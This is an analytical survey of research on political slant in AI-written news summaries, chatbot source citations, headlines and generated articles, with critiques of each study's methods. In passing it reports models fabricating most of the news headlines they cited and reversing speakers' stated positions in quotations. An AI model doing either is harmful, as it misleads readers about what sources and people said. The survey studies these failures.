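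Alessa and colleagues also found that some summaries favour the start of a text. They counted a summary as doing so if its similarity score was at least 0.05 higher for the first third of the interview than for the middle third. Among the older models, 4% to 6% of summaries met this threshold, compared with 13.0% of Qwen's and 17.6% of Gemma's. A model that favours the start could slant its summary of an article that presents one side's case first and the other's later, even if the model has no political leaning.

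Older systems seem to have changed an article's political slant more often than the browsers do. *P3Sum*, which presents a summariser designed to preserve the author's political perspective, found that existing systems altered the stance of news articles in more than half of their summaries.

Zhou and Tan (2023) tested four summarisers that predate chatbots by swapping politicians' names in news articles (*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*). They took 157,648 articles that mentioned Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced Trump or Biden with the other, or with Barack Obama or George W. Bush, and compared the summaries of the original and altered articles.

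One summariser copies sentences from the article and the other three write new ones. Those three named Trump less often than they named any other president in the same articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. Most summarisers associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

Zhou and Tan rightly decline to call these summaries anti-Trump. Whether being named less often hurts a politician depends on whether the article is about an achievement or a scandal. The three models had also learned to summarise from news from 2007 to 2015, when there was no Trump administration and Biden was vice president for most of the period, so the patterns probably reflect old news more than political preference. With so many articles, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the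 published tables give significance levels but not effect sizes.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) make the most direct claim of a left-wing tilt, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*. They collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights through Google News. Four models, all now long out of date (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2), wrote three summaries of each article: one with no political instruction, one from a pro-Democratic perspective and one from a pro-Republican one.

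The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones. If a classifier finds it harder to separate the default summaries from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones, the default is presumably closer to the Democratic version. Their *polarization index* is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's:

P = accuracy(Democratic vs default) − accuracy(Republican vs default)

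A negative number indicates a Democratic lean. The average over all models and topics was −2.83 percentage points. The largest lean was −9.49, for PaLM 2 on guns, while Vicuna was nearly neutral on average (−0.04).

These differences are small, and the classifiers were not much better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. On average they identified the Democratic summaries with 55% accuracy and the Republican ones with 58%. The index also depends on how the models carry out the partisan instructions. If a model changes more of the text when asked for a Republican version, perhaps because it imitates Republicans clumsily, the default summary will seem closer to the Democratic version even if it is neutral. The words that most distinguished the Republican summaries on guns included "find", "abide", "news" and "rare", which have no obvious connection to conservative arguments.

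Vijay and colleagues did not score the articles themselves, so their index also cannot distinguish bias the models introduced from bias already in the articles. All of the bias may have come from the articles.

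## Does slant enter when a model chooses and combines several sources?

A chatbot asked about the news usually has to find the pages first, unlike a browser button that summarises a page the reader has already opened. It sends a query to a search engine, picks some of the results and writes one answer from them. Slant can enter if the chatbot picks more sources from one side, or if it picks evenly from both sides but keeps more of one side's material in the answer.

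Suppose a reader asks about a bill to raise the minimum wage, and the system retrieves two articles in favour and none against. Even a faithful summary of both will lean left. The system introduced that slant when it chose the articles, before it began writing.

When chatbots choose sources, they cite a different mix of outlets from the one a news search engine returns. The mix also differs between chatbots, and the direction of its political lean varies. The evidence that models favour one side when they combine a fixed set of articles is much weaker, mainly because it depends on a single classifier.

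### Which outlets do chatbots cite?

The most direct audit is *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, by Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025). On seven days in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. They ran the same searches on Google News and used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to place each outlet on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). GPT-4o-mini and Claude cited outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini cited outlets slightly further to the left.

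A system could sit to the right of Google News and still be at the centre, because an earlier audit, cited by Minici and colleagues, found a left-leaning bias in Google's choice of outlets. Their test also covers only about 4,570 of the 5,446 results, presumably because the other sixth came from sites without a rating. This gap may matter most for Claude, which often cited official and campaigning sites such as whitehouse.gov and the American Civil Liberties Union. An outlet rating also cannot capture the slant of a White House page, which depends on who is president.

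All three models cited the New York Times and the Guardian less often than Google News did. Citing two large left-of-centre newspapers less often moves the average slant of the sources to the right, even if a system doesn't favour right-wing outlets. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also cited them less often and still ended up slightly to the left.

Business deals also seem to affect how prominently a model features an outlet. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with a publicly documented OpenAI partnership and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other systems did. But the Guardian, which announced a partnership in February 2025, was still among the outlets that the models cited less.

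The models also drew on fewer outlets than Google News, which returned about 20 per topic, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Claude. Gemini returned 15, which was not significantly different from Google News. Adding or dropping one outlet changes the political mix more when there are fewer of them. Telling the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference to the results.

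More recent chatbots also differ in which outlets they cite. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC articles in six languages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The researchers think these differences probably reflect legal and technical restrictions as much as each chatbot's ability to find sources. The BBC prohibits AI crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that ignore this, so chatbots from companies that comply will cite it less. If outlets on one political side block crawlers more often, chatbots will cite the other side more, even if nobody intends it.

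Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on facts, not political leaning, but their results show how much the choice of source matters. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5% arose because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. It is plausible that political framing passes from source to answer in the same way, and if so, a one-sided choice of sources will usually produce a one-sided answer.

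A small amount of evidence comes from outside the United States. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) looked at 287 answers from the web-search mode of an Icelandic system. Among citations to Icelandic outlets covered by a national media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The researchers call this exploratory because the survey covers the outlets' audiences, not the content of their reporting.

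### When a model goes by the outlet's name

When helping with fact-checks, models have favoured left-leaning outlets. *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 political statements, telling them whether each was true or false. The models had to prove or disprove each statement using ten listed outlets, with headlines, and then write a persuasive summary. The researchers ran each statement 160 times. The models' summaries mostly named the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner.

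The list had four left-leaning outlets and three each from the centre and right, so a model choosing at random would name a left-leaning outlet 40% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Claude still seem to clearly favour left-leaning outlets. Gemini's results provide very little evidence, because 99.4% of its summaries named none of the ten outlets.

Most of these citations were also made up. The researchers ran a news search and found nothing resembling more than nine in ten of the headlines that came with a source. The study therefore measures which outlets the models associate with a credible answer, not which articles they would find.

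This may be why the results for GPT-4o-mini conflict. It cited outlets to the right of those on Google News when it searched the web, but mostly named left-leaning ones from memory. The search engine, crawling rules and partnerships limit what the model can cite from the web, while only its associations with each outlet's name matter when it works from memory. The studies also use different baselines, with one comparing the model with Google News and the other with an even spread over ten outlets.

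*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an outlet's name from the effect of the article itself. It used 3,855 events for which AllSides had collected a left, a centre and a right article, and asked twelve models, most of them small, to choose one of the three. The models chose with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles.

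The models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centre articles, and the gap widened when they were shown the outlets' names. When right-leaning articles carried the name of a left or centre outlet, the models chose them more often. Khan and colleagues conclude that the outlet's name largely determines the choice. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. The smallest models showed weaker preferences.

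A preference for certain names is not necessarily political. In the study's other news tests, the models had to pick the story or outlet with the higher journalistic standards. If the right-leaning outlets in the sample have a worse record for accuracy, a model that chooses by reliability will seem to lean left. An outlet's record is also useful when a model cannot check a claim. To separate reliability from politics, researchers would need to compare left and right outlets with equally good records.

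### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Some partisan sites look like local newspapers, and chatbots cite them in answers about elections. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven chatbots and published the results in Politico's magazine in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. According to the Politico article, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

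NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits commercially if chatbots appear to need them. The count could still be accurate, but it does not by itself show a tilt toward either party or how many answers repeated a partisan site's framing. A chatbot might cite such a site only for the date of a debate.

A test published a month later by the American broadcaster NPR did find a slant toward Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and that 19 responses, about half the total, cited a network of supposed local news sites that promote Democratic candidates. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its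 source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann.

Local races get little coverage, and a site devoted to one candidate's policies closely matches a question about policies, so a model can give this answer without having a left-wing preference. Republicans could presumably exploit the same weakness. The sites belong to a group of 37 that mostly promotes Democrats but also promotes some nonpartisan candidates, such as judges. NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

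### Does the outlet's name also change the summary?

In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) tested whether models treat the same article differently under different outlets' names. They first had six models label 5,773 articles as left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), once without an outlet's name and once with each of nine names. The names had a large effect. By the study's formula, adding a name to an article from the larger dataset changed the label by an average of 0.53 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

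The labels tended to move towards the outlet's reputation, so the same text was labelled further right when attributed to Breitbart than to HuffPost. Park and Kim score agreement with reputation from 0 to 1. A model that ignores names gets 0.33, and the six models scored between 0.41 and 0.61. Invented names also had an effect in most cases. Names that sounded right-wing, such as "Patriot's Chronicle", moved Qwen's labels 0.36 to the right, but a name like Kalamazoo Beacon gives no clue to an outlet's politics.

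The effect on summaries was much smaller. Park and Kim had five of the models summarise articles under different names, and a separate classifier scored the summaries from 0 (left) to 2 (right).

| Model | Left outlet's name | Centre outlet's name | Right outlet's name | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | +0.06 |
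| Mistral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.02 |

The largest difference between left and right names is 0.07 on a two-point scale, and in two models the difference is opposite to the expected direction. All the published averages are multiples of one ninetieth, so each probably comes from 90 summaries. If so, Gemma's difference is equivalent to six summaries moving by one category, which could easily be chance.

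Park and Kim also found that adding a name changed how positively or negatively the summaries portrayed people and organisations, by about the same amount for left, centre and right names. Two summaries of the same article will differ somewhat even with the same prompt, and the comparison does not separate this variation from the effect of the name.

Five people also read summaries of ten articles. More than half the time, four of them gave different political labels to summaries of the same article written under different outlet names. The perceived shifts did not always match the outlet's politics, and several people placed a summary further left when it had a right-wing outlet's name. This test has the same gap, because nobody compared two summaries written under the same name.

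Individual examples are more striking than the averages. Gemma wrote that a speech by Barack Obama "cast Trump as a threat" when the article carried HuffPost's name, but left this out when it carried Breitbart's. Llama once added a note to its summary that the article could not be from Breitbart because its tone was liberal. Overall, these results give little support to the idea that outlet names cause browser summaries to drift towards the outlet. They matter more for research that uses models to rate slant, where the outlet's name should be hidden from the model.

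Park and Kim then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the labelling prompt repeatedly to reduce the effect of names. This worked for GPT-4.1, whose average shift fell from 0.53 to 0.19. They say it also made Qwen insensitive to names, but Qwen's average shift fell only from 0.88 to 0.77. Qwen's labels no longer matched the outlets' reputations. Its agreement score fell to 0.09, well below the 0.33 of a model that ignores names, so even the names of centre outlets were now changing its labels.

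### Combining left, centre and right articles

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) is the main study of how models combine sources. Its dataset, FairNews, has 742 articles about 181 events, drawn from a collection covering 27 American publications. Each event has at least one article from an outlet that AllSides rates as left, one from a centre outlet and one from a right outlet. The researchers asked 13 open models of different sizes, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, to write one comprehensive summary per event.

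They scored the summaries on five measures.

| Measure | How it works | Perfect score | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | 1 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Equal fairness | Share of sentences with the most common leaning minus share with the least common | 0 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Ratio fairness | Distance between the mix of leanings in the articles and in the summary | 0 | 0.41–0.59 |
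| Entity coverage | Share of the people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary mentions | 1 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Entity sentiment | Distance between the articles' and the summary's tone towards the two most frequent of these | 0 | 0.28–0.34 |

Both distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose the articles are 50% left, 25% centre and 25% right, and the summary is 80% left, 15% centre and 5% right. If neighbouring categories are one step apart, 10% has to move one step from centre to left and 20% has to move two steps from right to left, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5.

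Equal fairness measures balance and ratio fairness measures fidelity to the sources, so the two conflict whenever the articles are unevenly split. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had the best equal fairness score in its family and the worst ratio fairness score.

To test the models themselves for political slant, Huang and colleagues gave them equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary reflected each leaning.

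| Model | Left (%) | Centre (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4 | 21.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3 | 7.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8 | 18.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7 | 19.9 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 37.4 | 6.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2 | 5.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3 | 4.1 | 47.5 |
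| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 8.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 |

The centre got between 4% and 22%, and the right got more than a third in every model. The right's share was larger than the left's in ten of the 13 models. Only the smallest Qwen model clearly leans left, although Huang and colleagues describe the smaller Qwen models as left-leaning. The 3B model is almost evenly split, and the 7B model leans slightly right.

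### Is a third each the right target?

Equal numbers of articles need not produce equal shares in a good summary. One article may be longer or contain more new information. More importantly, three reports of the same event share much of their content. In the minimum wage example, all three would give the vote count and the new wage, and a summary of only such facts should be almost entirely "centre". It would get a nearly perfect score for neutral tone and the worst possible score for equal fairness.

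By this reasoning, centre text should often make up more than a third of a good summary, so a result of 4% is surprising. Either the models discard the plain facts and keep the partisan material, or the classifier fails to recognise centre text.

Huang and colleagues take the first view and suggest that the cause may be the training data or the task of summarising. But they measured the articles and the summaries differently. The articles' shares come from the outlets' AllSides labels, while the summaries' shares come from the classifier, which was trained on whole news articles rather than machine-written summaries. If the classifier labels few of the centre outlets' own articles as centre, even a perfectly balanced summary will seem to underrepresent the centre.

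Classifier errors of a plausible kind could produce almost the whole pattern. Suppose a summary really is a third left, a third centre and a third right. The classifier gets 90% of the left and right text correct and mistakes the rest for the opposite side. But it recognises only 20% of the centre text, labelling another 20% as left and 60% as right. It will then report

- left: (90% + 10% + 20%) / 3 = 40%
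- centre: 20% / 3 = 7%
- right: (90% + 10% + 60%) / 3 = 53%

Llama 3 8B scored 39%, 7% and 54%. These error rates are invented, so the match is not evidence that the classifier makes such errors. But it means readers cannot use the published shares to distinguish a biased model from a balanced one until someone also runs the classifier on the original articles.

All 13 models summarised the same events and the same classifier scored the summaries, so fixed error rates could not explain the differences between models. The classifier labelled 39% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's text right-leaning and 66% of Gemma 3 27B's, so their summaries must have differed noticeably. The difference may be political, or the classifier may be reacting to length or style. Smaller gaps between models may be chance.

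### Order and size

The researchers also varied which article came first, and found no significant effect on any of the five measures in 195 tests. The tests show that order does not make summaries more lopsided, but it could still affect which side they lean towards, since some models favour the start of a text when they summarise it. Equal fairness measures only how uneven a summary is, and not in which direction. If putting a right-wing article first changed the summary from 50% left, 10% centre and 40% right to 40% left, 10% centre and 50% right, the score would be 0.4 both times. With balanced articles, ratio fairness would not change either.

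Huang and colleagues found that medium-sized models were the fairest in each family. They based this partly on the area each model covers in a chart with one axis per measure. That area depends on the order of the axes and gives all five measures equal weight. No model was best on all five, so the fairest size depends on which measure matters most to the user.

### Correcting the combined summary with prompts or a judge

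Huang and colleagues tried four prompts on the medium-sized models. One told the model to avoid political bias and balance perspectives, and another described it as an unbiased assistant. A third gave step-by-step instructions, such as to identify the different sides and not add opinions. The fourth gave each publisher's name and leaning and asked for proportional representation.

None of the prompts helped every model on every measure. The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent results. Tone and the balance of leanings changed most, sometimes for the worse, while sentiment towards people and organisations hardly changed. All three families mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, so a prompt meant to make a summary fairer can cause it to leave out some of those whose views it should represent.

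The prompt that included the publishers' leanings produced the most neutral tone but the poorest summaries, judged by how many words they shared with the articles. The published size of this loss needs checking because it is 0.037 or 0.038 for all nine Llama and Qwen models, whichever article came first. Separate runs with random sampling would normally vary more.

The researchers also had the largest model in each family judge summaries by all the family's models. It compared the summaries two at a time, and the one with the most wins became the final summary. This method improved equal fairness with Llama and left the other measures about the same. With Qwen, it changed almost nothing. With Gemma, it brought the summaries closer to the articles' mix of leanings but made the other measures worse.

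Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's judge did worse because it was the smallest of the three. The judges' instructions included one example of a biased summary, which praised a Democratic senator's "brilliant" bill and said that a Republican "stubbornly" opposed it. Without a matching example of right-wing bias, the instructions may also have led the judges to penalise slant mainly when it favoured the left.

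## Do headlines and articles written by language models lean?

In one study of 14 articles about a single false claim, language models asked to write new headlines mostly kept the slant of the original ones. The study does not show whether the models lean left or right overall. When models wrote whole articles from a short summary or a list of opinions, they leaned left more often than right. The lean was large in some models and close to zero in others, and all of those models are now old.

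### Why a headline is a harder test than a summary

A summary of the minimum wage article has room for both forecasts. A headline writer has about ten words in which to name an actor, choose a verb and signal whether a disputed claim is true. Suppose the writer decides to lead with the restaurant association's forecast:

| Headline | Treatment of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Wage rise will cost 9,000 jobs, restaurants warn | Reported, and "warn" suggests it is right |
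| Restaurant lobby claims wage rise will cost 9,000 jobs | Doubted, through "lobby" and "claims" |
| Senate passes wage rise despite restaurants' false jobs claim | Denied |

Which of these headlines is fair depends on the evidence for the forecast. If the forecast is worthless, the third headline is accurate and the first is misleading. All three also omit the 200,000 workers who would be paid more, so a headline can be slanted by what it leaves out even if its wording is fair.

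### Headlines about a false claim in Springfield

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tested how models write headlines about a claim known to be false. In a presidential debate with Kamala Harris in September 2024, Donald Trump said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers collected 14 articles from 14 outlets, published over the next two days, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to write headlines for them. They dropped a sixth model, Grok, because its output was rarely coherent.

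The researchers used 12 versions of the prompt "Write a headline for this news article". They asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one or neither, and combined each of these options with and without a request for Associated Press style, and with and without a request that the headline summarise the article.

They then used keywords to sort the headlines into those that called the claim false, those that only cast doubt on it and those that did neither. This method matched human labels 79% of the time. They also measured whether each headline reversed the original headline's slant or made it significantly stronger.

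| Model | Called the claim false | Cast doubt on it | Did neither | Strengthened the slant | Reversed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

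On average, 53% of a model's headlines described the claim as false, and 19% did nothing to correct it. Some of those 19% are harmless. For example, one headline for a story about the nearby town of Findlay doesn't mention pets.

The models seem to have corrected the claim more often than the journalists did. Six of the 14 original headlines call it false, and three report that officials dismiss or deny it. The other five do neither, though the Haitian Times's phrase "racist claims" could count as casting doubt. A model that adds "false" to a headline departs from the original, but it introduces no slant if the article itself says the claim is false.

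### Did the Springfield headlines lean left or right?

To measure slant, Raman and colleagues labelled headlines for features such as whether they called Trump's statement false, racist or extremist. They used the combination of features most typical of left-leaning coverage as the left end of a scale, and the combination that differed from it most as the right end. A small neural network converted both combinations into embeddings, and a headline's score is its position on the line between them.

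The scores of the models' headlines correlated with those of the originals at 0.758, so most of the slant was inherited. But the correlation would be 1 even if a model moved every headline the same distance to the left. Raman and colleagues do not report the average shift, or whether the models more often strengthened a left or a right slant, so their results cannot show a lean in either direction.

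The scale is also questionable. Its right end is the opposite of left-leaning coverage and isn't based on headlines from right-wing outlets. If the left end includes calling the claim false, as seems likely, the scale partly treats accuracy as left-wing slant. In one published example of strengthened slant, the original Reuters headline said that Trump "shares falsehoods". The model's version said that he made false claims and spread "viral misinformation", and added that the moderators had fact-checked him. This is harsher, but much of the difference is extra information about the correction.

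The researchers checked the scale against their own ratings of headlines and found a correlation of 0.759. They report the same figure for the agreement between the two human raters, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

They also do not break down the results by outlet leaning or by prompt. A breakdown by leaning would mean little with these articles, because Media Bias/Fact Check rates only one of the outlets (Fox News) right and none left. It rates six left-centre, three neutral and three right-centre, and the Haitian Times has no rating. The Fox article was about a focus group's reaction to the claim, so an unusual headline for it could reflect the subject as easily as the outlet's politics.

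Each model wrote similar headlines whichever prompt the researchers used. The average cosine distance between the headlines' embeddings ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek to 0.13 for GPT-4o, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Asking for an "unbiased" headline therefore probably changed little, although embeddings can fail to reflect a single loaded word.

Only two of the 14 original headlines mention Haitians. The clearest change was that all five models mentioned the group's ethnicity more often, by 58 to 69 percentage points. Naming the group is more precise, but it may also tie Haitians more closely to the rumour in readers' minds. A left-right scale does not capture this consistent difference.

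### How well can people or models judge the slant of a headline?

People find it hard to see political slant in headlines, even when it is real. Cao and Wang (2021) showed this in *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, an early attempt to generate headlines with a chosen ideology using BART, a summariser that predates chatbots. In their most effective method, a classifier scored the partial headline for the chosen slant, left or right, and the system adjusted BART's internal state before each word to raise that score.

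Human raters then read pairs of headlines about the same story. When the pair came from real left and right outlets, the raters thought the headlines differed in stance only 60.8% of the time, and they correctly identified the sides in 73.3% of those cases. With pairs from the best system, they thought the headlines differed 42.5% of the time and correctly identified the sides in 53.9% of those cases, hardly better than guessing. For a story about the Obama administration's gun policy, the system's left headline was "u.s. moves to curb gun violence with new rules" and its right headline was "obama admin to tighten gun control laws".

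These figures give a rough idea of how hard it would be to detect a small lean. If raters guess whenever they see no difference, they will label real pairs correctly

0.608 × 0.733 + 0.392 × 0.5 = 64%

of the time, 14 points better than chance. Now suppose that a model's headlines differ from neutral ones by a tenth of the gap between left and right outlets. If the raters' advantage shrinks in proportion, they will be right about 51.4% of the time. It would take about 5,000 judgements to distinguish this from guessing. Cao and Wang used 80 stories, which is enough to compare deliberately slanted headlines but far too few to find a lean of that size.

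Language models can rate the slant of thousands of headlines cheaply, but not very accurately. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to label 12,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The models overused the "centre" label, so they would often rate a mildly slanted text as neutral. A headline alone gives a model much less information than the full articles and titles used in this test.

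A headline's wording can also mislead the scoring model. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how serious four Chinese models judged it to be. Showing them the article as well reduced the bias in their seriousness ratings by 54% to 80%. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, found that isolated headlines were difficult to code for implied causes and rhetorical tone. Its automated ratings tended towards false positives, so the paper treats its counts as upper limits. Studies of model-written headlines should therefore probably show the scoring model the article too, and check that it still rates only the headline.

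### Other studies of headlines

There is very little direct evidence of whether models' headlines lean when the prompt doesn't ask for a slant, because the other recent headline studies test something else. In the largest, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, four models wrote about 444,000 headlines in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi on 11 topics, such as blasphemy laws and the death penalty. The prompts included no article and told the models which side to take, so the headlines can show what arguments a model uses for each side, but not which side it would favour without that instruction.

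In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models reworded ten strongly slanted opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC to make them less partisan. The researchers cannot rule out that the rewording also changed some of the headlines' meaning.

Some readers have already seen headlines that no newsroom wrote. In April 2026, CJR, an American journalism magazine, described a Google experiment that used language models to rewrite headlines in search results. Google called the experiment small and said that any launch would not use a generative model, according to heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*. Google has also rewritten headlines in Discover, its news feed. The Decoder reports that Ars Technica used a headline to advise readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console, and Google changed it to "Steam Machine price revealed",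 which was false. That error has no political slant, but a similar one could change a headline about the denial of a disputed claim into one that presents the claim as fact.

### Articles written from a list of opinions

A language model has more room to introduce bias when it writes an article from a short prompt than when it writes a headline for an existing article, because it has to supply much of the content itself. Newspapers already publish AI-written articles, mostly without telling readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) examined 100 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

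Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, tested seven models on 31 political topics. They gave each model ten invented interview statements, attributed to named people, and asked for news articles that quoted them. One, three, five, seven or nine of the ten statements were left-wing, and the statements were either all blunt or all indirect. Each model wrote five articles for every combination of topic, left-wing count and style, which made 10,850 articles in total. GPT-4o then scored each article's headline, quotations and overall direction.

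Overall, 51% of the articles leaned left, 43% leaned right and 6% were neutral. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Chose the left statement when asked | Left articles | Right articles | Minority gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% | +25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% | +16.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% | +7.1 |
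| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% | +6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 49.0% | 46.0% | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 48.6% | 46.5% | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% | −0.8 |

The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time, but its articles were split almost evenly between left and right. For GPT-4o and both Qwen models, the difference between the number of left and right articles could be due to chance.

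The *minority gap* is the share of articles that lean left when left-wing statements are in the minority, minus the share that lean right when right-wing statements are. Articles by DeepSeek's model leaned toward a left-wing minority far more often than toward a right-wing one, while GPT-4o's leaned toward each at similar rates. This is the study's best evidence of a lean, because the two situations are the same except that the sides are swapped.

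The models rarely wrote neutral articles, even when the statements were evenly divided (11% on average). This was largely because the prompt told each model that it was a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage" and held a personal stance, and that it should aim for persuasive or even polarising articles. Yoo and Shin instead see it as a sign of the models' inherent bias, and argue that two statistical tests rule out the prompt as the cause. The first shows that left, neutral and right articles were not equally common, but an instruction to avoid neutrality would also produce that result. The second shows that the mix differed between the seven models, which all had the same instructions. This suggests that the models have tendencies of their own, but not that they would write so few neutral articles without the prompt.

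The scoring made neutral articles even rarer, because an article counted as neutral only if its points added up to exactly zero. An article with a neutral headline and conclusion, three accurate quotations from the left, and two from the right would score −1 and count as left-leaning.

Yoo and Shin also report that the models reversed the speaker's position in 33% to 38% of quotations, for example by having a right-wing speaker support a left-wing policy. In DeepSeek's articles, 67% of these reversals gave a right-wing speaker a left-wing position, compared with 52% to 56% for the other models. All seven models reversed blunt statements more often than indirect ones.

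Attributing false statements to someone is a worse fault in a news article than using a slanted adjective. But the rate at which the models did this needs checking, because the prompt let them "rewrite statements to fit your stance" as long as they did not present altered text as a direct quotation. GPT-4o also had to label every quoted speaker as left or right, with no option for a neutral quotation. Two people checked its labels and agreed almost perfectly, but they checked only 150 articles, all about immigration and all written by one model. The reversals already count towards each article's score, at three times the weight of an accurate quotation, so they are not separate evidence of slant.

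### Articles written from a summary

An older study, *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024), compared generated articles with real ones on the same subject. It used 2,100 real articles, 300 each on politics, business, sport, religion, LGBT issues, ecology and guns. Nine models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, received only the journalist's summary of each article and wrote three new articles of about 250 words from it: one with no political instruction, one in a left-wing style and one in a right-wing style. This produced 56,700 articles.

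A classifier estimated the probability that each text was right-wing or left-wing. The measure of bias is the change from the real article to the generated one:

shift = (P(right) − P(left)) for the generated article − (P(right) − P(left)) for the real article

If the real article scores 0.40 for right and 0.30 for left, and the generated one scores 0.25 for right and 0.45 for left, the right-minus-left difference falls from 0.10 to −0.20. The shift is −0.30, a move to the left.

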